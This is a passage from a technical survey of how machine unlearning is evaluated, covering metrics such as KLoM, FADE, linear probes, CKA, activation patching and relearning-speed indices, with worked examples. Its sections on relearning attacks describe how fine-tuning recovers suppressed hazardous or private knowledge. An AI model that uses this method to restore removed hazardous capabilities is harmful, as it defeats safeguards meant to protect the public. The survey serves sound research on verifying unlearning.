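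A good score doesn't guarantee a working model. Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2, almost a pass, although it had wrecked the model. The attack also doesn't measure knowledge of facts. NPO combined with training on the retain set overshot by this measure, with a score of 105.8, yet the model scored 54.6 on questions about the forget set, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. It assigned low probability to the text of the articles but could still answer many questions about what they reported. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 for its new method on the news articles. This is good evidence that the method resists this particular attack, but a stronger one might still succeed.

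### KLoM: 100 models against 100

Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model cannot show how much of the difference comes from random seeds. Georgiev and colleagues address this for image classifiers with the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the right class over the others. For each image, they collect the margins from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned models, and compute the KL divergence between the two histograms. They report both the average and the 95th percentile over many images, because the average can look good even when unlearning failed badly on a few images.

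If both histograms are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Suppose that the margin on one image averages 6 in the original models, 3 in the retrained models and −2 after gradient ascent. The divergence from the retrained models is then 4.5 nats for the original models and 12.5 nats for the unlearned models. Gradient ascent overshot the retrained mean and gave a worse match than leaving the original models unchanged.

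Georgiev and colleagues found that earlier methods often scored worse overall than leaving the original model alone. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) also used KLoM and found that gradient ascent mostly either changed the model too little or badly damaged it. A few runs seemed to forget 10 random images, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the scores. A developer who uses the retrained models to choose the best run therefore needs a fresh forget set to evaluate the method fairly.

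They also show mathematically why stopping early may not help. In a simple classification problem where the forget and retain sets are correlated, combining ascent and descent moves the original model in the opposite direction from the retrained solution, so every step makes the match worse. When the forget set is chosen at random, a retrained classifier should do about as well on the forgotten images as on new ones. For 1,000 forgotten images, their bound gives at most a 1.3% chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more. Driving accuracy on those images towards zero therefore moves the model away from the right target.

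KLoM improves on U-LiRA, an earlier test in which an attacker tries to distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. A classifier that guesses at random passes U-LiRA because it treats both kinds of example alike, but it fails KLoM because the retrained models it is compared with do not guess at random. Georgiev and colleagues note that the reference could be any useful set of models that does not depend on the forget set, including models trained with a different algorithm. If the algorithms differ, part of the distance might come from that difference.

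The main drawback is having to train so many models, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar protocol with more than 500 copies for that reason. KLoM also measures only margins on the chosen images. Georgiev and colleagues brought KLoM close to zero by training the original models to copy retrained models' outputs, but similar outputs don't show that the weights have lost the information.

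### FADE: sampling answers from both models

Cho and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on answers chosen in advance. Their Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE, adds the two directions of KL divergence:

FADE = KL(retrained‖unlearned) + KL(unlearned‖retrained)

FADE compares two models by sampling 100 answers to each question from each model, computing the log-probability of every answer under both models, and averaging the differences. Computing FADE between models retrained with different seeds gives a practical minimum that allows for retraining noise.

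On TOFU, none of the five methods came near that minimum. NPO and DPO often levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved the model farther from the retrained one as unlearning continued. A method called inverted hinge loss had nearly ideal forget quality and usefulness after forgetting 10% of TOFU, but it answered the question about the father's profession by repeating "the". Its damage was concentrated on the forget set, which the usefulness score does not cover.

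The DPO model's answers resemble those of the refusing model in the three-answer example. One of its most likely replies was that its understanding did not cover the subject. That reply had an NLL of 9.9 nats under the DPO model and 72.0 nats under the retrained model, which had learned to guess when asked such questions.

Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators that had to forget an artist's style. When asked for a picture in the style of Van Gogh, retrained models that had never seen his style consistently used another recognizable one. An unlearning method called EDiff produced pictures with little style. A classifier judged that 98% of them were not in Van Gogh's style, but FADE rose from 108.2 before unlearning to 327.8, compared with 1.92 between two retrained models. The bland pictures could reveal which artist the developer had removed. For image generators,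 FADE relies on an approximation to the likelihood, but an error large enough to reverse this result seems unlikely.

A high FADE does not show that a model still knows something. In the three-answer example, FADE is 2.20 for the original model and 7.23 for the refusing model. If another refusing model split its remaining probability of 0.11 evenly between the two genres, it would have no preference for the right one. Its FADE would be 6.03, nearly three times the original's, even though it would know nothing about Montenegro's genre and the original knows it well. FADE suits a claim that the forget set's influence is gone, but it penalizes refusal even when the developer wants the model to refuse.

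Sampling can also miss rare leaks. If an unlearned model reveals a telephone number once in 1,000 answers, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Sampling from the retrained model will not help, since that model is very unlikely to produce the number. A developer worried about a particular secret should compute its probability directly, under several prompts.

### Slightly altered inputs

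Two models can agree on every example in the forget set and still disagree on inputs very close to those examples. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested this by adding small amounts of random noise to forgotten images. They define residual knowledge around an image as

r = share of noisy copies the unlearned model classifies correctly / share the retrained model classifies correctly

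If the unlearned model recognizes 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognizes 40, the ratio r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains something specific to the forgotten image, and a value below 1 suggests that unlearning went too far.

One experiment removed half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. More than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under small perturbations. Methods that only continued training on the retain set left nearly as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent had the opposite problem. Its r was below 1 even without noise, and the resulting model classified only 39% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 91% for the retrained model.

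Hsu and colleagues also prove that, when inputs have many dimensions, even a model that meets the (ε, δ) definition is likely to disagree with the retrained one near some examples, unless unlearning is exact. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which may not hold for a good unlearning method. Two retrained models would also disagree on some noisy images. The value r = 1 does not account for these differences between retraining runs, because it is defined by comparing a retrained model with itself. The 7% would be easier to interpret beside the same figure for two independently retrained models.

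The average of r over a forget set can mislead too, because images with r = 0.5 can cancel out images with r = 1.5. Hsu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to stop recognizing noisy copies. This can lower r, but without a retrained model as a target there is no way to tell when to stop, which is the missing-targets problem again. They leave extending the remedy to text as an open question. In text, the nearest equivalent of a noisy image is probably a paraphrase, and a small KL divergence on one wording does not guarantee a small one on another.

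## Comparing what probes read from internal activations

Two models can give identical outputs even if the activations of one still carry information that the other never had. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. A classifier's last layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, and some directions in the activations may have no effect on the result. Suppose there are only two activations and the last layer ignores the second. A retrained model's activations for a forgotten image are (3, 0), and the unlearned model's are (3, 5). Both models give the same answer, but anyone who looks at the second activation can pick out the forgotten images. Researchers therefore also compare activations directly, often with linear probes.

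### Training a linear probe

*LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe for language models. The researchers pair each question with one right and one wrong answer, run the model on both texts, and record the activations h at the last token of each. They leave the model unchanged and fit a logistic regression to the activations:

P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a single number. They fit a separate probe at each layer, pick the best layer on a development set, and report the result on test questions.

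A probe also learns from its labels. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe with a weight for each activation can almost always fit 400 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new examples helps, but not if they share something with the training examples. A probe trained on some questions about Carmen Montenegro can learn to link the name with a birthplace, then give that birthplace for other questions about the same person, even if the model never knew it.

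### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. These random labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

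selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached nearly the same score by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

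*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective probe tested. The representations themselves may make random labels easier to learn.

Control tasks also don't replace a retrained model. Suppose that a probe has to say which of five equally common regions each TOFU author comes from, so chance is 20%. These hypothetical accuracies show how the split between training and test questions matters:

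| Model and labels | Same authors in training and test | Different authors |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, real regions | 85% | 55% |
| Unlearned model, random regions | 80% | 20% |
| Retrained model, real regions | 83% | 50% |

When the probe is trained and tested on the same authors, selectivity is 5 points, which correctly indicates that the probe mostly memorized names. When the test authors are different, memorized labels don't help, and selectivity rises to 35 points. Only 5 of those 35 points exceed what a model without the knowledge would give, because names are clues to regions and the retrained model scores 50%.

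*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter split. Its models learn sequences generated by artificial rules, then are fine-tuned on data from which some of those rules have been deleted. The researchers fit the probe only on sequences that follow the kept rules and test it where a deleted rule applies, so the probe cannot learn the deleted rules from its training labels. However, the probe succeeds only if the model represents deleted and kept rules in the same way.

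### A forgotten class that a retrained model can still separate

Yong and colleagues used seven unlearning methods to remove one of the ten classes, airplanes, from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on the labels of all ten classes. This probe classified airplanes correctly 98.2% of the time with the original model and 45.1% with the retrained model, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

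The table shows the probe's accuracy on airplanes against all three baselines. The last two columns give the residual fraction, which is 1 for the original model and 0 for the reference.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Points below the original | Residual fraction, chance as reference | Residual fraction, retrained model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 53.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
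| SCRUB | 46.0% | 52.2 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 48.8 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 44.0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 28.0 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 28.0 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 23.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 14.8 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Every method made progress compared with the original model but failed compared with chance. Retraining also failed by that second standard, which would make it appear to leave 40% of the knowledge behind. Only comparison with the retrained model separates the methods sensibly. SCRUB scores within a point of the retrained model, while POUR-P keeps almost three quarters of the original model's excess over it. This difference would not have shown up in the networks' own answers, because SCRUB and POUR-P both left models that classified 0% of the airplanes correctly.

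The retrained model could reach 45% without knowing about airplanes, because the probe's training labels supplied the class and features learned from birds, ships and trucks can partly separate airplanes from everything else. The model had also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs, which gave it more general features. A network trained from random weights might give a lower baseline.

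Small gaps in the table are hard to interpret because it includes only one retrained model, which is not enough to estimate how much scores vary between retraining runs. General damage to a network can also bring its score close to the retrained model's. The probe on the UNSIR network recovered only 23.9% of the other nine classes, compared with 98.3% for the retrained model, so its moderate score on airplanes is not evidence of selective forgetting.

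Other researchers have built this comparison into their scores. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures probe accuracy relative to that of the retrained model. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) adds up the information about the forgotten labels over a network's layers, then applies the residual fraction formula to the total.

### What a positive result means for a safety claim

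If a probe does clearly better on the unlearned model than on several retrained ones, that is good evidence that the forget set still influences the model. It's weaker evidence about what the model can do. In the two-number example, the probe reads an activation that the model's last layer ignores, so the information never affects an answer. The probe also needs labelled examples and access to activations, which an attacker may not have. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can find using real labelled examples from what someone could recover using only the released model. Users of a model on a company's servers normally can't see its activations, but anyone who downloads the weights can.

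Probe accuracy also did not predict how easily a model would relearn a class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on five airplane images and counted the epochs until each model recognized 90% of the airplanes in the test set. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD and POUR-D had high probe scores and recovered faster. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two of three runs that succeeded. But Amnesiac, which had a higher probe score than either, did not reach 90% in any of three runs. SCRUB, whose probe score matched the retrained model's, reached it in 4 or 5 epochs, although by then it misclassified every image from the other classes.

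Like a high WMDP score, a probe that picks the right option in a biology question does not show that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail to detect knowledge that is there. Suppose two activations have the same sign when a statement is true, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs when it is false. No straight line separates the true cases from the false ones, and a logistic regression fitted to all four sign combinations does no better than chance. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn the rule. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares such a probe with a linear one and finds little difference in results for the small models tested, but an evaluator cannot assume the same for a deliberately altered model.

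Further training can also move information to a different direction in the activations. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), image classifiers learned one task and then another, and probes for the first task became less accurate. A linear translation of the activations restored most of the lost accuracy, which means that much of the information had moved rather than disappeared. Evaluators should therefore train a new probe for each unlearned model instead of reusing one from the original model.

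A probe's results also depend on the form of its answers. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice probes on their RMU models and found accuracy close to chance. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trains a decoder to produce the answers as free text. The decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own output layer, trains on part of the forget set, and then answers held-out questions from the activations at a single layer. The paper reports that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while the decoder can still recover answers from its activations. However, a more powerful probe can also learn more by itself, so an evaluator has to train the same decoder on a retrained model before attributing the decoder's answers to surviving knowledge.

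### Similarity to the original and the retrained model

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' activations without training a probe. Both models process the same inputs. Their activations form two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each activation, minus the column's average. The formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ records how similar the first model's activations are for each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the second model. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model with a single activation gives an airplane, a bird and a ship the values −1, 0 and 1. A model that gives them 10, 0 and −10 has a CKA of 1 with it, because the arrangement is the same apart from scale and direction. A model that gives them −1, 1 and 0 has a CKA of 0.25 with it.

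CKA needs both the original and the retrained model as references. Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from an ImageNet classifier. Gradient ascent left a model with little similarity to the original, but on one set of test images it was also only 8% similar to the retrained model. Its representations had collapsed, which could be mistaken for thorough forgetting if the model were compared only with the original. A method that relabelled each forgotten image with the most plausible remaining class reached 91.6% similarity to the retrained model, but the original model was already 89.8% similar to it.

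Kim and colleagues also found that every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the retrained model, which they take as a sign that unlearning mainly changes the last layer. Some of that closeness is expected, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and inherits its accidental features, while a retrained model develops its own. Comparing the unlearned models with a second original, trained on all the data with a different random seed, would show how much of the closeness comes from the shared starting weights.

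Retraining noise also limits how similar any model can be to the reference. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ten retrained models had CKA values between 0.78 and 0.84 with one another on the forgotten class, so a value of 1 is not a realistic target. The original model, with no unlearning, averaged 0.58 with them. SCRUB, which did best on the probe, averaged 0.52, worse than the original. All seven methods fell outside the range for retrained models. The unlearned models' activations therefore differ from a retrained model's, but CKA does not show whether the difference is leftover knowledge, damage or harmless rearrangement.

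### Information shared with the original model

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much information about the forget set an unlearned language model still shares with the original. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be the original and unlearned models' activations for that text. Then

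information about Y in B = part found only in B + shared part

information about Y in U = part found only in U + shared part

They call the part found only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge." To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model's final hidden layer to predict Y, while pushing the two probes to agree. The better the probes predict Y while agreeing, the more information the models share. If half the texts belong to the forget set, perfect prediction scores 1 bit and guessing scores 0. A score of 0.41 bits means giving the right label a probability of about 0.66 on a typical text.

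For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on TOFU, they report these figures, in bits:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | not reported | 0.002 | |

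Even RMU's 0.08 bits looks like a trace of the forget set when compared with the retrained model's 0.002 bits. But the precision of these figures is doubtful. The sum in each row is, by definition, the information in the original model, so it should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits.

Recognizing that a text belongs to the forget set is also different from knowing the facts in it. Braun (2026) warns in *Excess Separability* that a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use any difference between them. One earlier probe for detecting training data scored an AUC of 69.8% on texts split by date, where 50% is chance. When both sets came from the same source, it scored 54.0% and 51.9%. On TOFU, a probe might simply recognize the forgotten authors' names, but the retrained model receives the same names and scores almost zero, which is evidence against that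 explanation.

Residual knowledge seems related to risk. Its correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was between 0.60 and 0.71 in the three model families tested. But the estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is more informative than a low one. RMU's estimate was only 0.08 bits, yet in the earlier experiment an RMU model regained nearly all its biology score after five training examples. That experiment used a different model and subject, but RMU works by disturbing activations, which could easily hide information from a linear probe.

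### Testing whether the original model can use the activations

Activation patching replaces some of one model's activations with another's while the model runs. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to find the layers at which forgotten knowledge is still recoverable. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) needs both the original and the retrained model, and they calculate it for each question as follows:

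1. Give the original model the question and the right answer, and record the average log-probability of the tokens that contain the fact.
2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict those tokens with the retrained model's. The fall in log-probability, Δ₁, shows how much the original depends on knowledge that the retrained model lacks. Repeat for every layer, and keep those where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
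3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ₂.
4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ at each layer, count negative ratios as 0 and ratios above 1 as 1, and average them with Δ₁ as the weight.

The score is 1 if the unlearned model's activations hurt the prediction as much as the retrained model's do, and 0 if the original model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's activations.

Lee, Kim and Jo compared patching with the logit lens, which feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's output layer and reads the resulting probabilities. One example uses a TOFU question whose answer is "historical fiction" and a model trained to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

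| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Share erased, by patching | Share erased, by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For these five layers, the weighted average by patching is (0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / 4.249, or 0.20. Across all the relevant layers it is 0.21, compared with 0.80 by the logit lens. The logit lens fails here because it uses a fixed linear readout, and unlearning had apparently moved the information to directions that this readout doesn't cover. The original model's remaining layers could still use that information.

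Patching therefore gives stronger evidence than a probe does that a model's own layers can turn the information into an answer. Those layers belong to the original model, however, so a high UDS could also mean that the unlearned model stores the knowledge in a form only its own later layers can read. Damage to the unlearned model can also raise the score. If Δ₁ is 1.5, a Δ₂ of 1.5 and a Δ₂ of 6 both count as complete erasure, although the second is far worse than what the retrained model causes. Lee, Kim and Jo advise checking the model's general abilities alongside UDS, which ranked first among 20 metrics in their own tests.

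UDS can also vary widely between kinds of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.08 overall, but 0.62 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes" and so changes the deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a person's name and so changes only the output. An evaluator who tested this model mainly with yes/no questions would have greatly overestimated how much it had lost.

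## Comparing how fast models relearn

Unlike probes and activation patching, which examine a model as it is, a relearning test trains the model further and needs two comparison models. The original model usually provides the target score, since the knowledge counts as recovered once the unlearned model scores about as well as the original did. A retrained or filtered model provides the baseline for how quickly the unlearned model reaches that score.

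### The Anamnesis Index

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, put both comparisons into one number for image classifiers. They define relearning time as the number of training steps a model needs before its accuracy on the forgotten classes comes within a margin, α, of the original model's. The Anamnesis Index (anamnesis is Greek for recollection) is then

AIN = relearning time of the unlearned model / relearning time of the retrained model

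An index of 1 means that the unlearned model relearns as fast as a model that never saw the forget set. An index far below 1 suggests that information remains. Chundawat and colleagues also treat an index far above 1 as a warning, because the procedure may have changed the weights so much that an outsider could tell that something had been removed. They added the margin, α, because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but took very long to match the original exactly. They suggest setting α between 5% and 10%. A much wider margin pushes every index towards 1, and a much narrower one makes the results unstable.

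In the airplane experiment by Yong and colleagues, the retrained models that reached the 90% target took 44 to 48 epochs, so 46 is a reasonable denominator for this kind of calculation.

| Unlearning method | Epochs to reach 90% | Index |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 4–5 | 0.09–0.11 |
| POUR-D | 15–16 | 0.33–0.35 |
| SSD | 25–35 | 0.54–0.76 |
| Amnesiac | not reached | none |

The index cannot include runs that never reach the target. Leaving out the three retrained models that failed makes retraining look faster than it was, which raises every index in the table. SCRUB's low index is doubtful for another reason. When its model reached the target, it misclassified every image that wasn't an airplane, and a model can score perfectly on airplanes by labeling every image an airplane. A relearning target should therefore include a minimum score on the retain set.

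Chundawat and colleagues compared two of their own unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. One trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on artificial images, leaving out any image the original classified as possibly belonging to the forgotten class. Its index was 0.81. The other method adjusted the original's weights. It cut accuracy on the remaining classes from 84% to about 20%, yet its index was 0.11, so a badly damaged network can still relearn quickly.

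The index was unreliable for some other networks, where the retrained model reached the target in a single epoch and the index for the imitation method rose above 200. The opposite error occurred on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The weight-adjusting method left one network with 99.4% accuracy on the digit it was supposed to forget, yet its index was 1, a perfect score. The index should have been 0, because a network that already meets the target needs no relearning. The researchers probably counted whole epochs and recorded one for both networks. Evaluators can avoid both errors by counting single steps, using a task on which the retrained model needs dozens of them, and publishing both counts beside the ratio.

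### What has to match

The two models should be trained on the same relearning examples, in the same order and with the same batch size, and given the same test afterward. (The examples may teach the answers, which is a separate problem.) The learning rate should not necessarily be the same. Suppose that at one rate the retrained model takes 100 steps and the unlearned model takes 300, for an index of 3. If the unlearned model takes only 60 steps at another rate, and 100 is still the retrained model's best result, the index is 0.6. Using only the first rate would have made surviving knowledge look like unusually thorough forgetting.

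Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and used the best score at each point in the run. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest rate separately for each model. They also fine-tuned with the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) used in pretraining, because a different one slowed the attack.

The comparison should also use the same target score for both models, because comparing their gains is misleading when they start from different scores. Suppose an unlearned model starts at 25% and a retrained model at 40%, and both reach 60% after 100 steps. The unlearned model has gained 35 points and the retrained model 20, but part of the unlearned model's gain only undid the damage that had pushed it below the retrained model.

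Counting steps to a common target avoids this mistake, but a model that starts lower has further to go. If both models take 100 steps to reach the target, but the unlearned model needs its first 40 to get back to 40%, where the retrained model started, then it covers the same range in 60 steps that the retrained model covers in 100. The index is 1 for the whole run and 0.6 when measured from 40%. The 0.6 is better evidence about surviving knowledge, while the full count of 100 steps is better evidence about how much training an attacker would need. Readers can calculate both if evaluators publish the whole learning curve.

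### Matching outputs, different relearning speeds

Lee and colleagues made a bilingual model imitate an English-only one, and their experiment is the best evidence that comparing outputs cannot predict relearning speed. The bilingual model had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The researchers also ran the experiment on arithmetic, where the original model had 300 million parameters and had trained on English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. The retrained model in that version trained on more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

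For both subjects, the imitating models trained on the full mixture of data, including the forget set, to minimize KL(retrained‖copy), which fell almost to zero. Relearning ran for 500 steps, which was about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of the arithmetic mixture.

Arithmetic gave the same result as Korean. The copy that started from the original's weights relearned much faster than the retrained model at every learning rate, while the copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the retrained model. Less training probably doesn't explain why the retrained model was slow. In the Korean experiment it was trained on only half as many tokens as the original, but the randomly initialized copy had trained on both languages and was just as slow. In the arithmetic experiment, the original and retrained models had trained for the same number of steps. The fast copy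 did differ from the other models in having two rounds of training instead of one. This seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, but giving the retrained model a second round would show whether it mattered.

The fast copy would do extremely well on KL divergence or FADE when measured on the text used for the imitation. But very different weights can produce the same outputs, and some of those weights are only a few training steps away from weights that produce good Korean.

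A very bad starting score doesn't prevent a model from relearning quickly either. When Lee and colleagues combined gradient ascent on Korean with ordinary training on English, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 nats per token to more than 30. With another method, which pushes the model towards guessing uniformly among all tokens, the loss levelled off at about 12. Models unlearned in these ways still regained Korean quickly.

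The researchers also mixed random noise into an unlearned model's weights and then trained the noisy model to imitate the unlearned one. The larger the share of noise, the more slowly the model relearned. The relationship was roughly linear for Korean, but for arithmetic the noise had to make up more than half of the mixture before it helped much. On their scale of resistance to relearning, the plain unlearned model scores 0 and a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores 1. At its strongest setting, the method matched the filtered model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute that retraining would have taken. This is good evidence that the fast copy owed its advantage to what was left of the original's weights. The two methods of Chundawat and colleagues fit the same pattern, since the one that started from random weights had the index closer to 1.

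### RMU against three kinds of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured relearning in larger models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in that is closer to the hazardous subjects. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, filtered in three ways. Document filtering dropped whole pages about medicine. Token masking kept the medical words in the input but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

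At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach this target as a model unlearned with RMU, the token-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Dividing the RMU model's token count by the reference model's gives an index of 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is the reference. An evaluator who chose document filtering could report that RMU comes fairly close to a model without medical knowledge, but RMU would appear to have removed very little if the reference were token removal.

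All three filtered models were trained on less medical text than the original, but the document-filtered one probably learned the most medicine of the three, because only the token filters caught medical sentences on pages about other subjects.

Before fine-tuning, RMU also had by far the worst score, with a loss on the medical test about three times that of token removal. That apparent advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same contrast between filtering and circuit breaking, a method related to RMU.

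Rathi and Radford also estimate that token removal slowed learning of medicine during pretraining by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. This means the token-removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model pretrained with one 7,000th of the compute. The factor measures how far behind the filtered model was, which is easy to confuse with how long it would take to catch up. A filtered model already knows English, biology and much else that makes medical papers easier to learn, so fine-tuning can close the gap with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

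### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi used almost the same design and found a way to slow relearning much more than filtering does. They removed the 20% of the pretraining text that was most medical, which included 99% of the medical documents. To train their DETER models, they also took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining. For comparison, they applied RMU to a model pretrained on the filtered text.

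The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The losses were measured before fine-tuning and are in nats per token, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the number of PubMed tokens each model needed to predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Model | General text | PubMed text | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.02 | +0.21 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
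| Filtered, then RMU | +0.06 | +4.05 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +8.04 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the RMU model took 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn as the filtered model, whereas in Rathi and Radford's experiment the filtered model took 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. The main reason is probably the model RMU was applied to. Rathi and Radford appear to have used an unfiltered model, which still had its medical knowledge after RMU. Glarou and Jaggi used a model that had little relevant knowledge to suppress, so the extra tokens mostly went toward undoing RMU's disturbance. An index above 1 for an unlearning method is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says what the model knew before unlearning.

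Comparing gains can also be badly misleading, as these figures show. To reach the target, the filtered model had to improve by 0.21 nats, the RMU model by 4.05 and the DETER model by 8.04. Divided by the number of tokens each model needed, these gains are about 2, 27 and 4 nats per million tokens. By that measure DETER relearned about twice as fast as the filtered model, although it took 20 times as long to reach the target.

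The ratio of 20 has a very small denominator. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model needed two or three steps, the RMU model about four and the DETER model 51. The difference between filtering and RMU is roughly one step. DETER's lead is far too large to come from rounding, but the ratio would be 25 or 17 if the denominator were exactly two or three steps. The researchers averaged over three fine-tuning runs but pretrained each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. The result is more convincing because the ratio grew with model size. DETER needed 3 times as many tokens as filtering at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million, 14 times at 521 million and 20 times at a billion.

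### What the models had relearned

A model could reach the target without recovering the original's medical knowledge. The filtered model started only 0.21 nats from the target, and a few training steps on the style and vocabulary of research papers might close that gap. Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing the smaller models on medical questions when they reached the target. At 521 million parameters, the loss on the correct answers, relative to the unfiltered model, was as follows:

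| Model | PubMed tokens | Loss on medical questions before | Loss after reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Filtered by token | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model could predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model, but it had become slightly worse at answering questions about medicine and was no closer to the unfiltered model on them. The RMU model had returned almost exactly to the filtered model's level, which suggests that RMU had added suppression that four steps of fine-tuning removed. DETER kept a larger deficit even after 13 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model received.

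It would therefore be wrong to say that a model "relearned medicine after 100,000 tokens", even though the count is right. For a safety claim, the target should be the ability that people are worried about, tested in a different form from the relearning data. The choice of target could also change the ranking. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past the target, DETER still did worse on medical questions than the model with the weaker filter, but by the end it had lost its advantage over the model filtered by token, the stronger filter, and the two were level.

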